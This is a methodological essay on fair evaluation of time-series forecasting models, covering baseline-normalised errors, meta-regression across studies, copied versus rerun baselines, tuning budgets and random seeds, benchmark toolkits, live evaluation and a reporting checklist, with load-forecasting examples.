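When two models face exactly the same test, dividing their errors by the baseline's error doesn't change their ranking, but the baseline's error can still be used to check that the tests match. The seasonal naive forecast needs no training, so two teams that score it on the same values, scaling and windows must get the same error. If one paper reports a seasonal naive error of 0.512 on ETTh1 and another reports 0.560, their tests differ. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, papers on these benchmarks almost never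 report the seasonal naive error.

### Estimating how hard each forecast is

A better denominator would be the lowest error that any model could reach. Nobody knows that limit for real data, and *It's TIME* (Qiao et al., 2026) points out that forecasting also has no human standard to use instead.

Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, estimate the difficulty of each test case from the data. They take the input window and the values that actually followed, and split both into cycles of different frequencies. For each frequency *f*, the squared coherence γ²(*f*) is the share of the future's variation that has a linear relationship with the past. It lies between 0 and 1. If S(*f*) is the future's variation at that frequency, the reference error is

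Δ² + Σ<sub>f</sub> S(*f*)(1 − γ²(*f*))

where Δ is the difference between the means of the two windows. Predictability is 1 minus the reference error divided by the variance of the future values, or 0 if that would be negative. For windows of 96 steps, it averages 0.75 on Electricity and 0.35 on Weather.

The reference error identifies hard cases well. Feng and colleagues ran five models, including PatchTST and DLinear, and the correlation between the reference error and a model's actual error was typically 0.8 or more. Dividing by the reference error works less well. It is a lower limit only for a restricted class of linear forecasts, and trained models can beat it because they have learned from the whole training period. In 9 of the 24 combinations of dataset and horizon in their main results, the five models' average error was below the reference error. At 96 steps, the average error was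 0.69 times the reference on Electricity and 1.46 times on ETTm1. The same five models would look about twice as good on Electricity as on ETTm1, so this correction does no better than dividing by the error of the seasonal naive forecast.

One correction factor per dataset would also fail because difficulty affects models differently. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the five models' errors all lay between 0.381 and 0.391. When Feng and colleagues grouped the test cases by predictability, TimesNet did better on hard cases, while DLinear caught up or took the lead on easy ones. They also found that the mix of easy and hard cases changes over time within a dataset. Testing on an easier stretch of the same series would therefore favour DLinear, and rescaling the averages could not correct for that. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for easy and hard cases, which requires both the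 individual forecasts and the data.

### Regression over many papers

A meta-regression treats each published error as a data point and estimates how errors vary with the features of the studies. Hopf, Hartstang and Staake (2023), in *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, did this for load forecasts up to a week ahead. They gathered studies from four literature reviews and a short search of their own, and dropped those without a clear MAPE or sample size. That left 421 models from 59 studies. Their regressions have the form

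MAPE<sub>ij</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> + β × feature<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

for model *i* in study *j*. The intercept α<sub>j</sub> is a separate constant for each study. Meta-analyses usually give more weight to results with a smaller variance, but forecasting papers rarely report one. Hopf and colleagues instead used the logarithm of the sample size, which they calculated as the number of days times the number of meters or other observation points.

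Forecasts for individual households or buildings had a MAPE 25.2 percentage points higher than forecasts for a whole power system. The MAPE of forecasts for substations and groups of consumers did not differ reliably from that of whole-system forecasts. Each extra half hour in the forecast's time step lowered the MAPE by 0.39 points. The forecast horizon and the year of publication had no significant effect.

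The MAPE was 15.9 points lower for LSTMs than for linear regression, and 15.7 points lower for hybrids of neural networks with other methods. For whole power systems, support vector machines (an older machine-learning method) and networks with one hidden layer did best. Only one study at that level had tested an LSTM, so the regression across studies could not estimate its effect there.

A study intercept removes the effect of whatever all models in a paper share, such as the dataset, test period, cleaning and error formula. Suppose linear regression has a MAPE of 40% and an LSTM 30% in a paper on household load, while linear regression has 4% and a support vector machine 3% in a paper on a national grid. Averaging each model's figures gives 30% for the LSTM, 22% for linear regression and 3% for the support vector machine, which makes the LSTM look worst. With an intercept for each study,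 only differences within a paper count, and the LSTM is 10 points better than linear regression.

Meta-regression cannot remove the effects of differences between the models within a paper. If the LSTM was the team's own proposal and had forty tuning trials, while the linear regression had one, that difference still affects β. If 6 of the 10 points in the household paper come from poor tuning of the linear regression, the meta-regression still attributes all 10 to the LSTM. Adding more papers with the same imbalance in tuning would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

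Hopf and colleagues did not code tuning, including the number of trials and the search method, or which model was the study team's own. Their variables are the MAPE, horizon, time step, publication year, number of days, number of observation points, grid level, type of algorithm and study. They note that time-series and benchmark models mostly served as reference models, and some of these baselines may have been weak. For individual consumers, simple benchmark rules had a MAPE 19.9 points lower than linear regression, and a well-fitted regression should not normally do that much worse than a simple rule. However, the standard error is 14.2 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

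The intercept also means that a study covering only households contributes nothing to the comparison between households and power systems, so the 25-point estimate is based only on the studies that covered more than one level. Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that part of the estimate may come from the MAPE's sensitivity to low loads. They also did not control for datasets that several studies share. Their coefficients cannot correct an individual figure either. For example, subtracting 15.9 points from linear regression's 4% on the national grid to estimate an LSTM's error gives a negative number.

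Two solar meta-regressions have similar gaps. *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021) analyses 1,136 errors from 66 papers. Errors averaged 2.7% when the test lasted a single day and about 10% when it was longer, which suggests that some teams chose a favourable day. But the regression combines nine error measures into one outcome without adjusting for which one a paper used. Nguyen and Müsgens did adjust for the baseline behind each skill score, along with climate, horizon, inputs and other factors. Their regressions explain 21% of the variation in skill up to an hour ahead, 51% from one to six hours and 46% beyond that, which leaves about half or more unexplained. Neither study included tuning as a variable.

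Meta-regression is thus better at finding large patterns in a literature, such as the effect of a one-day test, than at ranking models. Future studies could at least record which model each team proposed, since almost every paper makes that clear. If the same algorithms consistently did better as proposed models than as baselines in other papers, the difference would give a rough estimate of the bias.

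### Copied or rerun baselines

The argument for copying a rival model's published error, rather than rerunning the model, is that its developers probably tuned it better than a competitor would. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in 67.1% of the papers it analysed, all from research on networks of linked data points, at least one baseline result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already reported for the same method. Some of those better values may have come from luck or an easier set-up, in which case the share overstates how often reruns are weak. It is still high enough to be a serious argument against trusting reruns.

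The case for rerunning is that all models then face the same test. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, show how copying can fail even when every copied number is correct. The original iTransformer receives calendar information, such as the time of day, but the original PatchTST does not. They ran both models with and without it on data from 137 solar plants, for forecasts 96 steps ahead:

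| Model | MSE with calendar inputs | MSE without |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.197 | 0.221 |
| PatchTST | 0.196 | 0.225 |

In a table that used each model in its original form, iTransformer's error would be 12% lower than the other model's (0.197 against 0.225). With the same inputs, the two errors are practically equal. Moretti and colleagues conclude that researchers should combine new results with published ones only if the evaluation set-up is identical.

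Some published errors are also hard to reproduce. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) used the official code of Time-LLM, a forecaster built on a large language model, and got an MSE of 0.405 on ETTh1, where the original paper reports 0.362. It left Time-LLM out of its comparison because of such discrepancies. *Teaching Time Series to See and Speak* (2025) notes that the Time-LLM paper gives worse short-term results for some baselines than those baselines' own papers do. It took Time-LLM's long-term errors from a third paper and its short-term errors from the Time-LLM paper. It explains these choices, but choosing between several published values for the same model can influence the ranking.

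*Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) describes copying baseline figures as common practice in another field, prediction from linked database tables, and its authors admit to having done it themselves. They argue that most copied baselines are not comparable, even if each figure is reproducible, because teams tune differently and later corrections to a dataset can invalidate older results.

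Combining results from different runs can distort a comparison even within one project. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that choose and tune models automatically, found that combining its original result files with those of a later, partial rerun raised one tool's share of wins from 57.1% to 61.2%. The paper's rule is that results from different runs are comparable only if the team measured every tool again together.

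### What parameter counts reveal

The number of weights in a network should be much easier to reproduce than its error. The count doesn't depend on test data or a random seed, and anyone with the code and settings can repeat it. Ait Yahia and colleagues compared published counts with their own counts from the official code for the same models. FITS is a small model that forecasts from a series' main frequencies, and TimeBase is a very small model for periodic data. All the counts are for the Electricity dataset with a look-back of 720 steps.

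| Model | Horizon | Counts in papers | Count from code, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FITS | 96 | 462 | 11,800 |
| FITS | 720 | 10,500 and 133,600 | 21,000 |
| SparseTSF | 96 | 4,509 | 145 |
| SparseTSF | 720 | 920 and 1,000 | 925 |
| TimeBase | 96 | 214 | 214 |

The lowest and highest published parameter counts for FITS differ by a factor of 289. They refer to different horizons, but according to the code this explains less than a factor of two. Other possible causes are a different cut-off frequency or separate weights for each customer. The count of 10,500 is half the count from the code, probably because each weight in FITS is a complex number, which some researchers count as one parameter and others as two. The papers do not give enough detail to determine which explanation is correct.

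Where Ait Yahia and colleagues could identify the exact configuration, their counts matched the published ones, so careless counting is unlikely to be the main problem. Papers may instead have used the same model name for networks with different settings, which is more worrying because those networks would also have different errors. A reader who combined an error from one paper with a size from another could be describing a model that nobody ran.

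### When a cross-paper inference is reasonable

Researchers who copy baseline figures from other papers can check some of them by rerunning the original code. *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (2026) copied all its baseline figures, but only after rerunning the original TS2Vec code without changes. The rerun gave average accuracies of 0.826 and 0.706 on two collections of datasets, against published values of 0.830 and 0.712. This supports the TS2Vec figures but provides little evidence about the other copied baselines.

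*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares pretrained forecasters with published results for the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic price zones. The study first reran the two published baselines, and their average errors came within about 0.01 percentage points of the published figures. On the 2025 test data, the pretrained models beat the baselines by 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points on average, roughly a hundred times the largest mismatch. Differences in set-up therefore cannot explain the gap, although some of the pretrained models may have been trained on data from the test period.

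Without such a rerun, comparing two papers is reasonable only under three conditions. Both teams should have used the same version of the evaluation code on the same data, which rules out differences such as a discarded last batch. The look-back window and any extra inputs should match, or each team should have chosen them in a documented search. The gap in error also has to be far larger than the effects of tuning. In the experiments described earlier, tuning lowered errors by 7% to 18%, and a longer look-back lowered them by up to 36%. A 5% gap between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, while a 60% gap would be hard to explain by tuning alone, though leakage could still produce it.

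Even a small gap can be informative if the new model has the higher error. DLinear's best tuned error for 96-step forecasts on Weather is 0.168. If a new network scores 0.175 on exactly the same test, its developers have not shown an improvement over DLinear, even if their own run of DLinear gave 0.196. More tuning of DLinear could only widen the gap. If the new network scores 0.165, the published figure is not enough to show which model is better, because a slightly better search might have brought DLinear below 0.165.

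## What would a controlled comparison have to hold fixed?

A controlled comparison has to hold fixed everything that can change the error, except the thing the claim is about. The data, test code and metric should always be the same for every model. Whether the inputs, normalisation and search space should also match depends on the claim, so a team should write down its claim before it trains anything.

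### Architecture or complete system

Suppose a team adds an attention layer to a load-forecasting network, so that the forecast for one building can draw on recent readings from other buildings. To test whether the layer improves forecasts, the team needs two networks that differ only in that layer. If the team instead wants to show that its finished system forecasts better than a rival's, each side can choose its own inputs and preprocessing, because a user gets the whole system. Only the available data, the budget and the scoring have to match.

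Many papers claim that one architecture is better than another but test only complete systems. Moretti and colleagues consider the defence that benchmarks ranking complete systems have driven progress in image recognition and protein folding, and that the M competitions in forecasting showed the value of training one network on many series. They reply that nobody can tell from such a ranking which part of the winning system to reuse. That is a good objection to papers about architectures, but it matters less to a grid operator who only wants the best system.

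### Data and information

The team next fixes the exact data file, the start dates of the validation and test periods, and the rules for cleaning and rescaling. Then it fixes what information each model may use at the time of the forecast.

Extra inputs can matter as much as a new architecture. Shchur and colleagues ran two pretrained forecasters on 42 tasks, with and without outside variables such as prices or promotions. With these inputs, the skill score of Chronos-2 rose from 40.9% to 47.0% and that of TabPFN-TS from 34.1% to 42.5%, cutting their errors by about 10% and 13%. Most pretrained models cannot use such inputs. That disadvantage is fair in a test of complete systems, but a test of architectures should give the inputs to all models or to none.

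Models also differ in whether they can use the identity of each series. A global model uses the same weights for every series, and a local model has separate weights for each. A hybrid shares most of its weights but keeps a few for each series, so it can learn, for example, that building 17 is a bakery, but it has no such weights for a building that was missing from the training data. Teams often treat this choice as an implementation detail, although it can determine how models rank.

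How to set the look-back window also depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about buildings with little history, all models should have the same window. Otherwise, each model's window should be chosen from the same list of lengths.

### One search space or one per model?

If all models share a search space, a team can't give its own model a better-chosen range of learning rates than it gives rival models. But the shared range may contain good settings for one model and miss those for another. *CombinationTS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme version of this problem the "fairness trap", in which all models run at one fixed setting that suits only some of them. It contrasts this with the "best trap", in which a team reports the best of many results, which is partly luck.

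A shared hyperparameter search space can be unfair to some models. Giving each model its own space avoids this, but the team will know its own model's good ranges far better than anyone else's. A reasonable compromise is to use common ranges for the hyperparameters that all models share and take the remaining ranges from each model's original paper. If any model's best value lies at the edge of a common range, the team should widen that range for every model.

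In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) chose not to hold network size fixed when they compared variants of the LSTM. They argued that the variants use their weights differently, so giving each the same number could favour some of them.

### Three meanings of an equal budget

Suppose the new network takes an hour to train and the old one takes ten minutes. An "equal" tuning budget could then mean any of the following:

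| Rule | New network | Old network |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | 40 trials, 40 hours | 40 trials, under 7 hours |
| Equal compute | 40 trials, 40 hours | 240 trials, 40 hours |
| Tune until 20 trials in a row bring no gain of 1% | unknown in advance | unknown in advance |

Giving each model the same number of tuning trials is easy to plan and check, but it ignores how long a slow network takes to train and favours models that are easy to tune. Equal compute is closer to the choice that a company with one graphics card faces, although the result then depends on the hardware and on how well each model's code is optimised.

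Tuning each model until its gains stop comes closest to finding the lowest error it can reach. But a search can stall for 20 trials and then improve, and a model with a longer search has more chances of a lucky validation score. For a claim about architecture, the same number of trials for each model is probably the best default, if the team publishes the validation error of every trial. Readers can then see whether either model was still improving and estimate the result for any smaller budget.

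Baczek, Zhylko and colleagues (2023) gave each combination of model and dataset the same compute in *TSPP*, NVIDIA's benchmarking toolkit. Each got one week on a machine with eight graphics cards, or 1,344 card-hours. On traffic readings taken every five minutes, they also repeated the tuning search for several look-back windows, with the same budget for each. When the window grew from 24 to 288 steps, the mean absolute error of N-BEATS fell from 1.94 to 1.74, while that of the Temporal Fusion Transformer rose from 1.57 to 1.64.

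The longer history may have hurt the second model, but so may a smaller search. A longer window usually makes training slower, so the search can test fewer settings in the same time, as Baczek and colleagues point out. A comparison under equal compute therefore cannot separate the effect of the window from that of the smaller search.

### From tuning to the final score

The team should tune every model on the validation period alone and decide in advance whether to retrain the selected models with the validation data included. Retraining lowered the error on about half of the datasets that Madhusudhanan and colleagues tested and raised it on most of the others.

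Nobody should compute a test error until all the searches have finished, and the paper should state this rule explicitly. Baczek and colleagues describe using a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, but the formula for their tuning objective measures the loss on the test set. This may just be careless notation, but readers can't be sure from it that the test data played no part in choosing the hyperparameters. If researchers find a bug after seeing the test results, they should rerun every model, not only the one that did badly, and report both sets of results.

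Next, the team retrains each chosen setting with new random seeds, because the best result in a search is partly due to luck. With a 48-step window, the Temporal Fusion Transformer had an error of 1.583 in the search by Baczek and colleagues, but averaged 1.627 when they retrained it more than 100 times.

Researchers commonly train a model with three random seeds, but this may miss rare failures. On a dataset of Wikipedia page views, Baczek and colleagues trained DeepAR, a recurrent network, 64 times with its best settings. Its average error was 9,109 with a standard deviation of 47,456, while the other models' averages were between 308 and 332. A few of the 64 runs must have failed badly. If two did, a team using three seeds would have had about a 90% chance of missing both, and might have reported that DeepAR's error was comparable to the other models'.

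The team scores the forecasts with metrics and averaging rules it chose beforehand, then tests whether the differences hold across datasets. Running more seeds cannot replace that test. Baczek and colleagues propose a t-test over seeds for each dataset, and their printed formula wrongly divides the combined standard deviation by the number of runs instead of by its square root. With 256 runs, that makes the test statistic 16 times too large, so trivial differences would look significant.

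### What the full design costs

Suppose a team compares 8 models on 14 datasets at 4 horizons, with 40 tuning trials for each combination. The searches require 8 × 14 × 4 × 40 = 17,920 training runs. Retraining the best configuration from each search with three seeds adds 8 × 14 × 4 × 3 = 1,344, for a total of 19,264. At 15 minutes per run, that takes about 4,800 hours on one graphics card, or 25 days on eight. A large laboratory could easily run this comparison, but many university groups could not.

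The team could save most of that cost in several ways:

| Design | Trainings, including final seeds | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 19,264 | – |
| 7 datasets | 9,632 | precision: the standard error across datasets grows by about 41% |
| 10 trials per search | 5,824 | a fair chance for models that are hard to tune |
| Tuning at one horizon only | 5,824 | settings that suit the other horizons |
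| 2 versions of one model | 4,816 | any conclusion about the other models |

Tuning models at only one horizon may bias the comparison. Wang and colleagues found that on volatile data, transformers needed very different hyperparameters at different horizons, while simpler models did well with the same ones throughout. A team that tuned every model at 96 steps and reused the settings at 720 would therefore put the transformers at a disadvantage.

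The last row is the best compromise for a team testing a new layer, because it keeps all the datasets, horizons and trials and drops only the six models that have no bearing on whether the layer helps. Stopping weak trials early saves further time. For early development, Shchur and colleagues offer a subset of 20 of their 100 tasks that gives roughly the same ranking as the full set. The subset is useful for discarding bad ideas but too coarse to separate models that perform similarly.

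### Changing one part at a time

The LSTM study by Greff and colleagues is still a good example of how to test parts of a network. They made eight variants of the standard LSTM, each with one change, such as removing one of the gates that control the network's memory. They tested all nine networks on speech, handwriting and music data, and tuned each of the 27 combinations of network and dataset with a separate random search of 200 trials. The 5,400 training runs took almost 15 years of processor time.

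For each combination, they compared the 20 trials with the best validation results. None of the eight changes significantly improved on the standard LSTM. Removing either the forget gate, which lets the network erase old information, or the output activation function significantly worsened the results on all three tasks. Because every variant had its own search, badly chosen hyperparameters are an unlikely explanation. However, the best learning rates for two of the tasks were above the range searched. The tasks also differ from load forecasting, so the method applies there better than the results do.

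Moretti and colleagues applied the same idea to modern forecasting models. They used four datasets (Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar), forecast 96 steps ahead and ran three seeds. In one experiment, they added series-specific weights to models that lacked them and removed them from models that had them. The table shows the MSE of two models on Electricity, and bold marks the version each model's developers released.

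| Model | Shared weights only | With some weights per series |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | **0.154** | 0.139 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | **0.151** |

The released version of TimeMixer beats the released version of iTransformer by 2%. When both models use only weights shared across series, iTransformer wins by 14%, and when both have some weights specific to each series, it wins by 8%. A paper that compared the released versions would attribute TimeMixer's lead to its way of mixing time scales, when the lead comes from a few weights in its normalisation step. Moretti and colleagues found those weights only by reading the code.

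Series-specific weights do not always reduce error. On Traffic, they raised iTransformer's error by 6%, so a team cannot correct for them by subtracting a standard amount. The experiment also used the same hyperparameters with and without these weights, unlike the LSTM study. Separate tuning might have narrowed or widened some of these gaps.

Calendar inputs affected error on Traffic as well as on the solar data. They lowered PatchTST's error from 0.383 to 0.355 and iTransformer's from 0.444 to 0.409, but slightly raised Crossformer's.

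They then built a simple network in which they could swap the part that processes time. With calendar inputs, weights per series and tuning, the four versions using plain layers, convolutions and two kinds of attention all had errors between 0.129 and 0.130 on Electricity. TimeMixer also scored 0.129, while a recurrent version scored 0.147. The choice among the four leading designs therefore mattered far less than whether each series had some weights of its own.

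Architecture still made some difference. PatchTST had the lowest error on Electricity (0.125) and on Traffic (0.345, against 0.362 for the next best model). Part of its lead on Traffic could come from having no separate weights for each series, since such weights hurt other models there. When another experiment removed iTransformer's attention between series, the feature it is named for, the error hardly changed on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar.

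Results on Weather show why the configuration should suit the data. Its 21 variables measure different things, such as temperature and wind. A separate linear regression for each variable had an MSE of 0.144, lower than every neural network in the comparison, while one regression shared by all of them had 0.174. (PatchTST did better than both on absolute error.)

### Testing many combinations

When a study changes one part of a single network, the result may depend on the rest of that network. Wang and colleagues therefore split forecasting models into five stages that can each be swapped out, from transforming the input to transforming the output. Across six datasets, they drew 600 random combinations of look-back window, horizon, learning rate and network size, and tested every version of a part under the same combinations. They report the average error and its spread as well as the best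 result.

Their main finding comes from comparing two versions of the encoder, the stage that usually contains the attention layers. One was a transformer, and the other was empty, passing its input on unchanged. On ETTh1, the empty encoder had an average error of 0.439 and the transformer 0.510. On Electricity, which has far more series than the other datasets, the transformer was better by 6%.

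The average error is what someone could expect from picking settings at random, but most users tune. For 96-step forecasts on ETTh1, the empty encoder led by 14% on average error but by only about 2% when each encoder's best run was used. Much of the difference on that dataset therefore comes from the transformer's sensitivity to its settings rather than from how well it can forecast when tuned. The average also depends on which settings the designers include, and adding more unsuitable learning rates will make sensitive networks look worse.

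They found that splitting a series into several time scales did not reliably help by itself, and concluded from TimeMixer's lower errors that the scales also need to interact. But they copied those errors from the original TimeMixer paper, and they say in a footnote that the figures are not directly comparable. TimeMixer's lower errors may come from the interaction between scales, or from differences in tuning or test conditions.

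Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Holistic Models*, tested a wider range of parts. They divided forecasting models into 11 design choices with 49 options in total, which allow more than a million combinations. They ran only enough models for every valid pair of options to appear together at least once, about 136 per horizon, on 13 datasets. This sample can show whether two options work well together, but it gives little information about effects that depend on three or more.

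Normalisation accounted for 63.0% of the explained variation in error, and the network architecture for 8.0%. These shares depend on the options tested, which included no normalisation. That option was far worse than the rest, while the two best methods were almost equal. Few competitive models today skip normalisation, and among models that all normalise well, it would explain much less of the variation and architecture probably a larger share. The study is good evidence that a normalised model should not be compared with an unnormalised one, but weaker evidence that architecture hardly matters.

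### What the toolkits fix

A benchmark toolkit can take over part of the protocol, so that each team does not have to build its own. Four examples make different choices:

| Toolkit | What it fixes | What it leaves open or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TFB (2024) | 116 tasks, split ratios and a bundled set of models | outside inputs and probabilistic forecasts |
| TSPP (2023) | splits, training code and compute budget on four datasets | whether the results hold on other data |
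| fev-bench (2025) | 100 tasks with forecast dates, available inputs, metrics and averaging | model code, tuning and history length |
| TIME (2026) | 98 tasks with cleaned data, horizons and test windows | outside inputs and models trained on each dataset |

TFB splits its datasets by fixed ratios. Qiao and colleagues object that fixed ratios ignore how people would use the forecast. If a series covers 18 months, for instance, the last 20% is less than four months and may contain no winter. For TIME, they chose horizons and test periods for each dataset, using expert judgement and suggestions from a language model, so that the test covers complete seasonal cycles. This makes the benchmark more realistic but harder to extend, because another team could reasonably make different choices for a new dataset.

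The toolkits also differ in whether they include model code. Bundled code ensures that everyone who tests PatchTST uses the same implementation. Shchur and colleagues left models out of their software because bundled versions become outdated and depend on old libraries. Their software stores the full task description with every result, so a reader can check that two results come from the same test. But two teams can still submit differently tuned versions of one model under one name.

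Fev-bench also gives confidence intervals for the difference between two models. The software draws 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this 1,000 times. The interval shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, though the method treats related tasks as independent.

### Forecasts lodged before the outcome

Live evaluation keeps models and their developers from seeing the test data in advance, which no fixed dataset can guarantee. On platforms such as TS-Arena and LiveHouse-TS, models produce their forecasts before the outcomes exist. For example, a model might receive a region's electricity load up to Sunday night, submit its Tuesday forecast on Monday morning, and be scored on Wednesday. The model cannot have trained on Tuesday's load, and its developers cannot have tuned it on that day or dropped the day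 from the test after seeing a bad result.

Live evaluation controls little else. One team may have tuned its model for a month while another uses default settings, and one may use weather forecasts that another lacks. Live evaluation is therefore a good test of complete systems but not of their architectures, unless someone enters two versions of a model that differ in a single part. A developer could also enter ten versions of a model and report only the one that happened to score best.

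The test period is also short at first. Three months of forecasts for 50 neighbouring substations contain only one winter, and the same cold week affects all of them. A model that joins in spring is tested on different days from one that joined in January, so the platform should compare the two only on dates that both forecast. If developers update their models between rounds, a year's average error may cover several versions of the same model. The platform also needs a rule for outcomes that the data provider later corrects.

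Shchur and colleagues regard live tests as a complement to fixed benchmarks because developers may have to wait months for results. A hidden test set, as in data-science competitions, gives results faster, but the organisers have to limit the number of attempts, and researchers cannot see which series their model fails on. Once the outcomes of a live test are public, later models can train on them, and the test period becomes an ordinary test set.

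### A reporting checklist

Moretti and colleagues propose a standard card for describing forecasting models. It covers the look-back window, missing values, scaling, outside inputs, weights shared across series and whether the model can forecast new series. Because the card describes the model, it has no entries for the data split, the tuning budget or the test code, which a later reader also needs.

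The following checklist adds them, with example entries for the invented study of attention between buildings. Errors from two papers are not comparable if the data, split, inputs, test or score differ, but if only the tuning differs, a large gap may still be evidence that one model is better. Comparing the seasonal naive error in each paper is a quick way to check that both used the same test.

| Item | Example entry |
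|---|---|
| Claim | Attention between buildings lowers the day-ahead error; the two networks differ in nothing else |
| Data | Hourly load of 200 offices, file version 1.2 with checksum |
| Split | Training to June 2024, validation to December 2024, test on all of 2025 |
| Preparation | Missing hours not scored; scaling computed from the training period |
| Inputs | Past load, calendar and archived weather forecasts for both networks |
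| Weights per series | Eight per building in both networks |
| Earlier training | None; both networks start from random weights |
| Look-back | Chosen separately from 168, 336 and 720 hours |
| Tuning | Random search, 40 trials each, ranges and all validation errors published; 25 preliminary runs of the new network |
| Final training | Best validation MAE, no retraining on validation data, 10 seeds |
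| Test | One forecast every midnight, no windows dropped, run once after tuning |
| Score | MAE in kilowatts, averaged over 24 hours and then over buildings; seasonal naive error 4.1 |
| Results | Error for every building and seed, including failed runs |
| Code | The exact version and settings that produced the published table |
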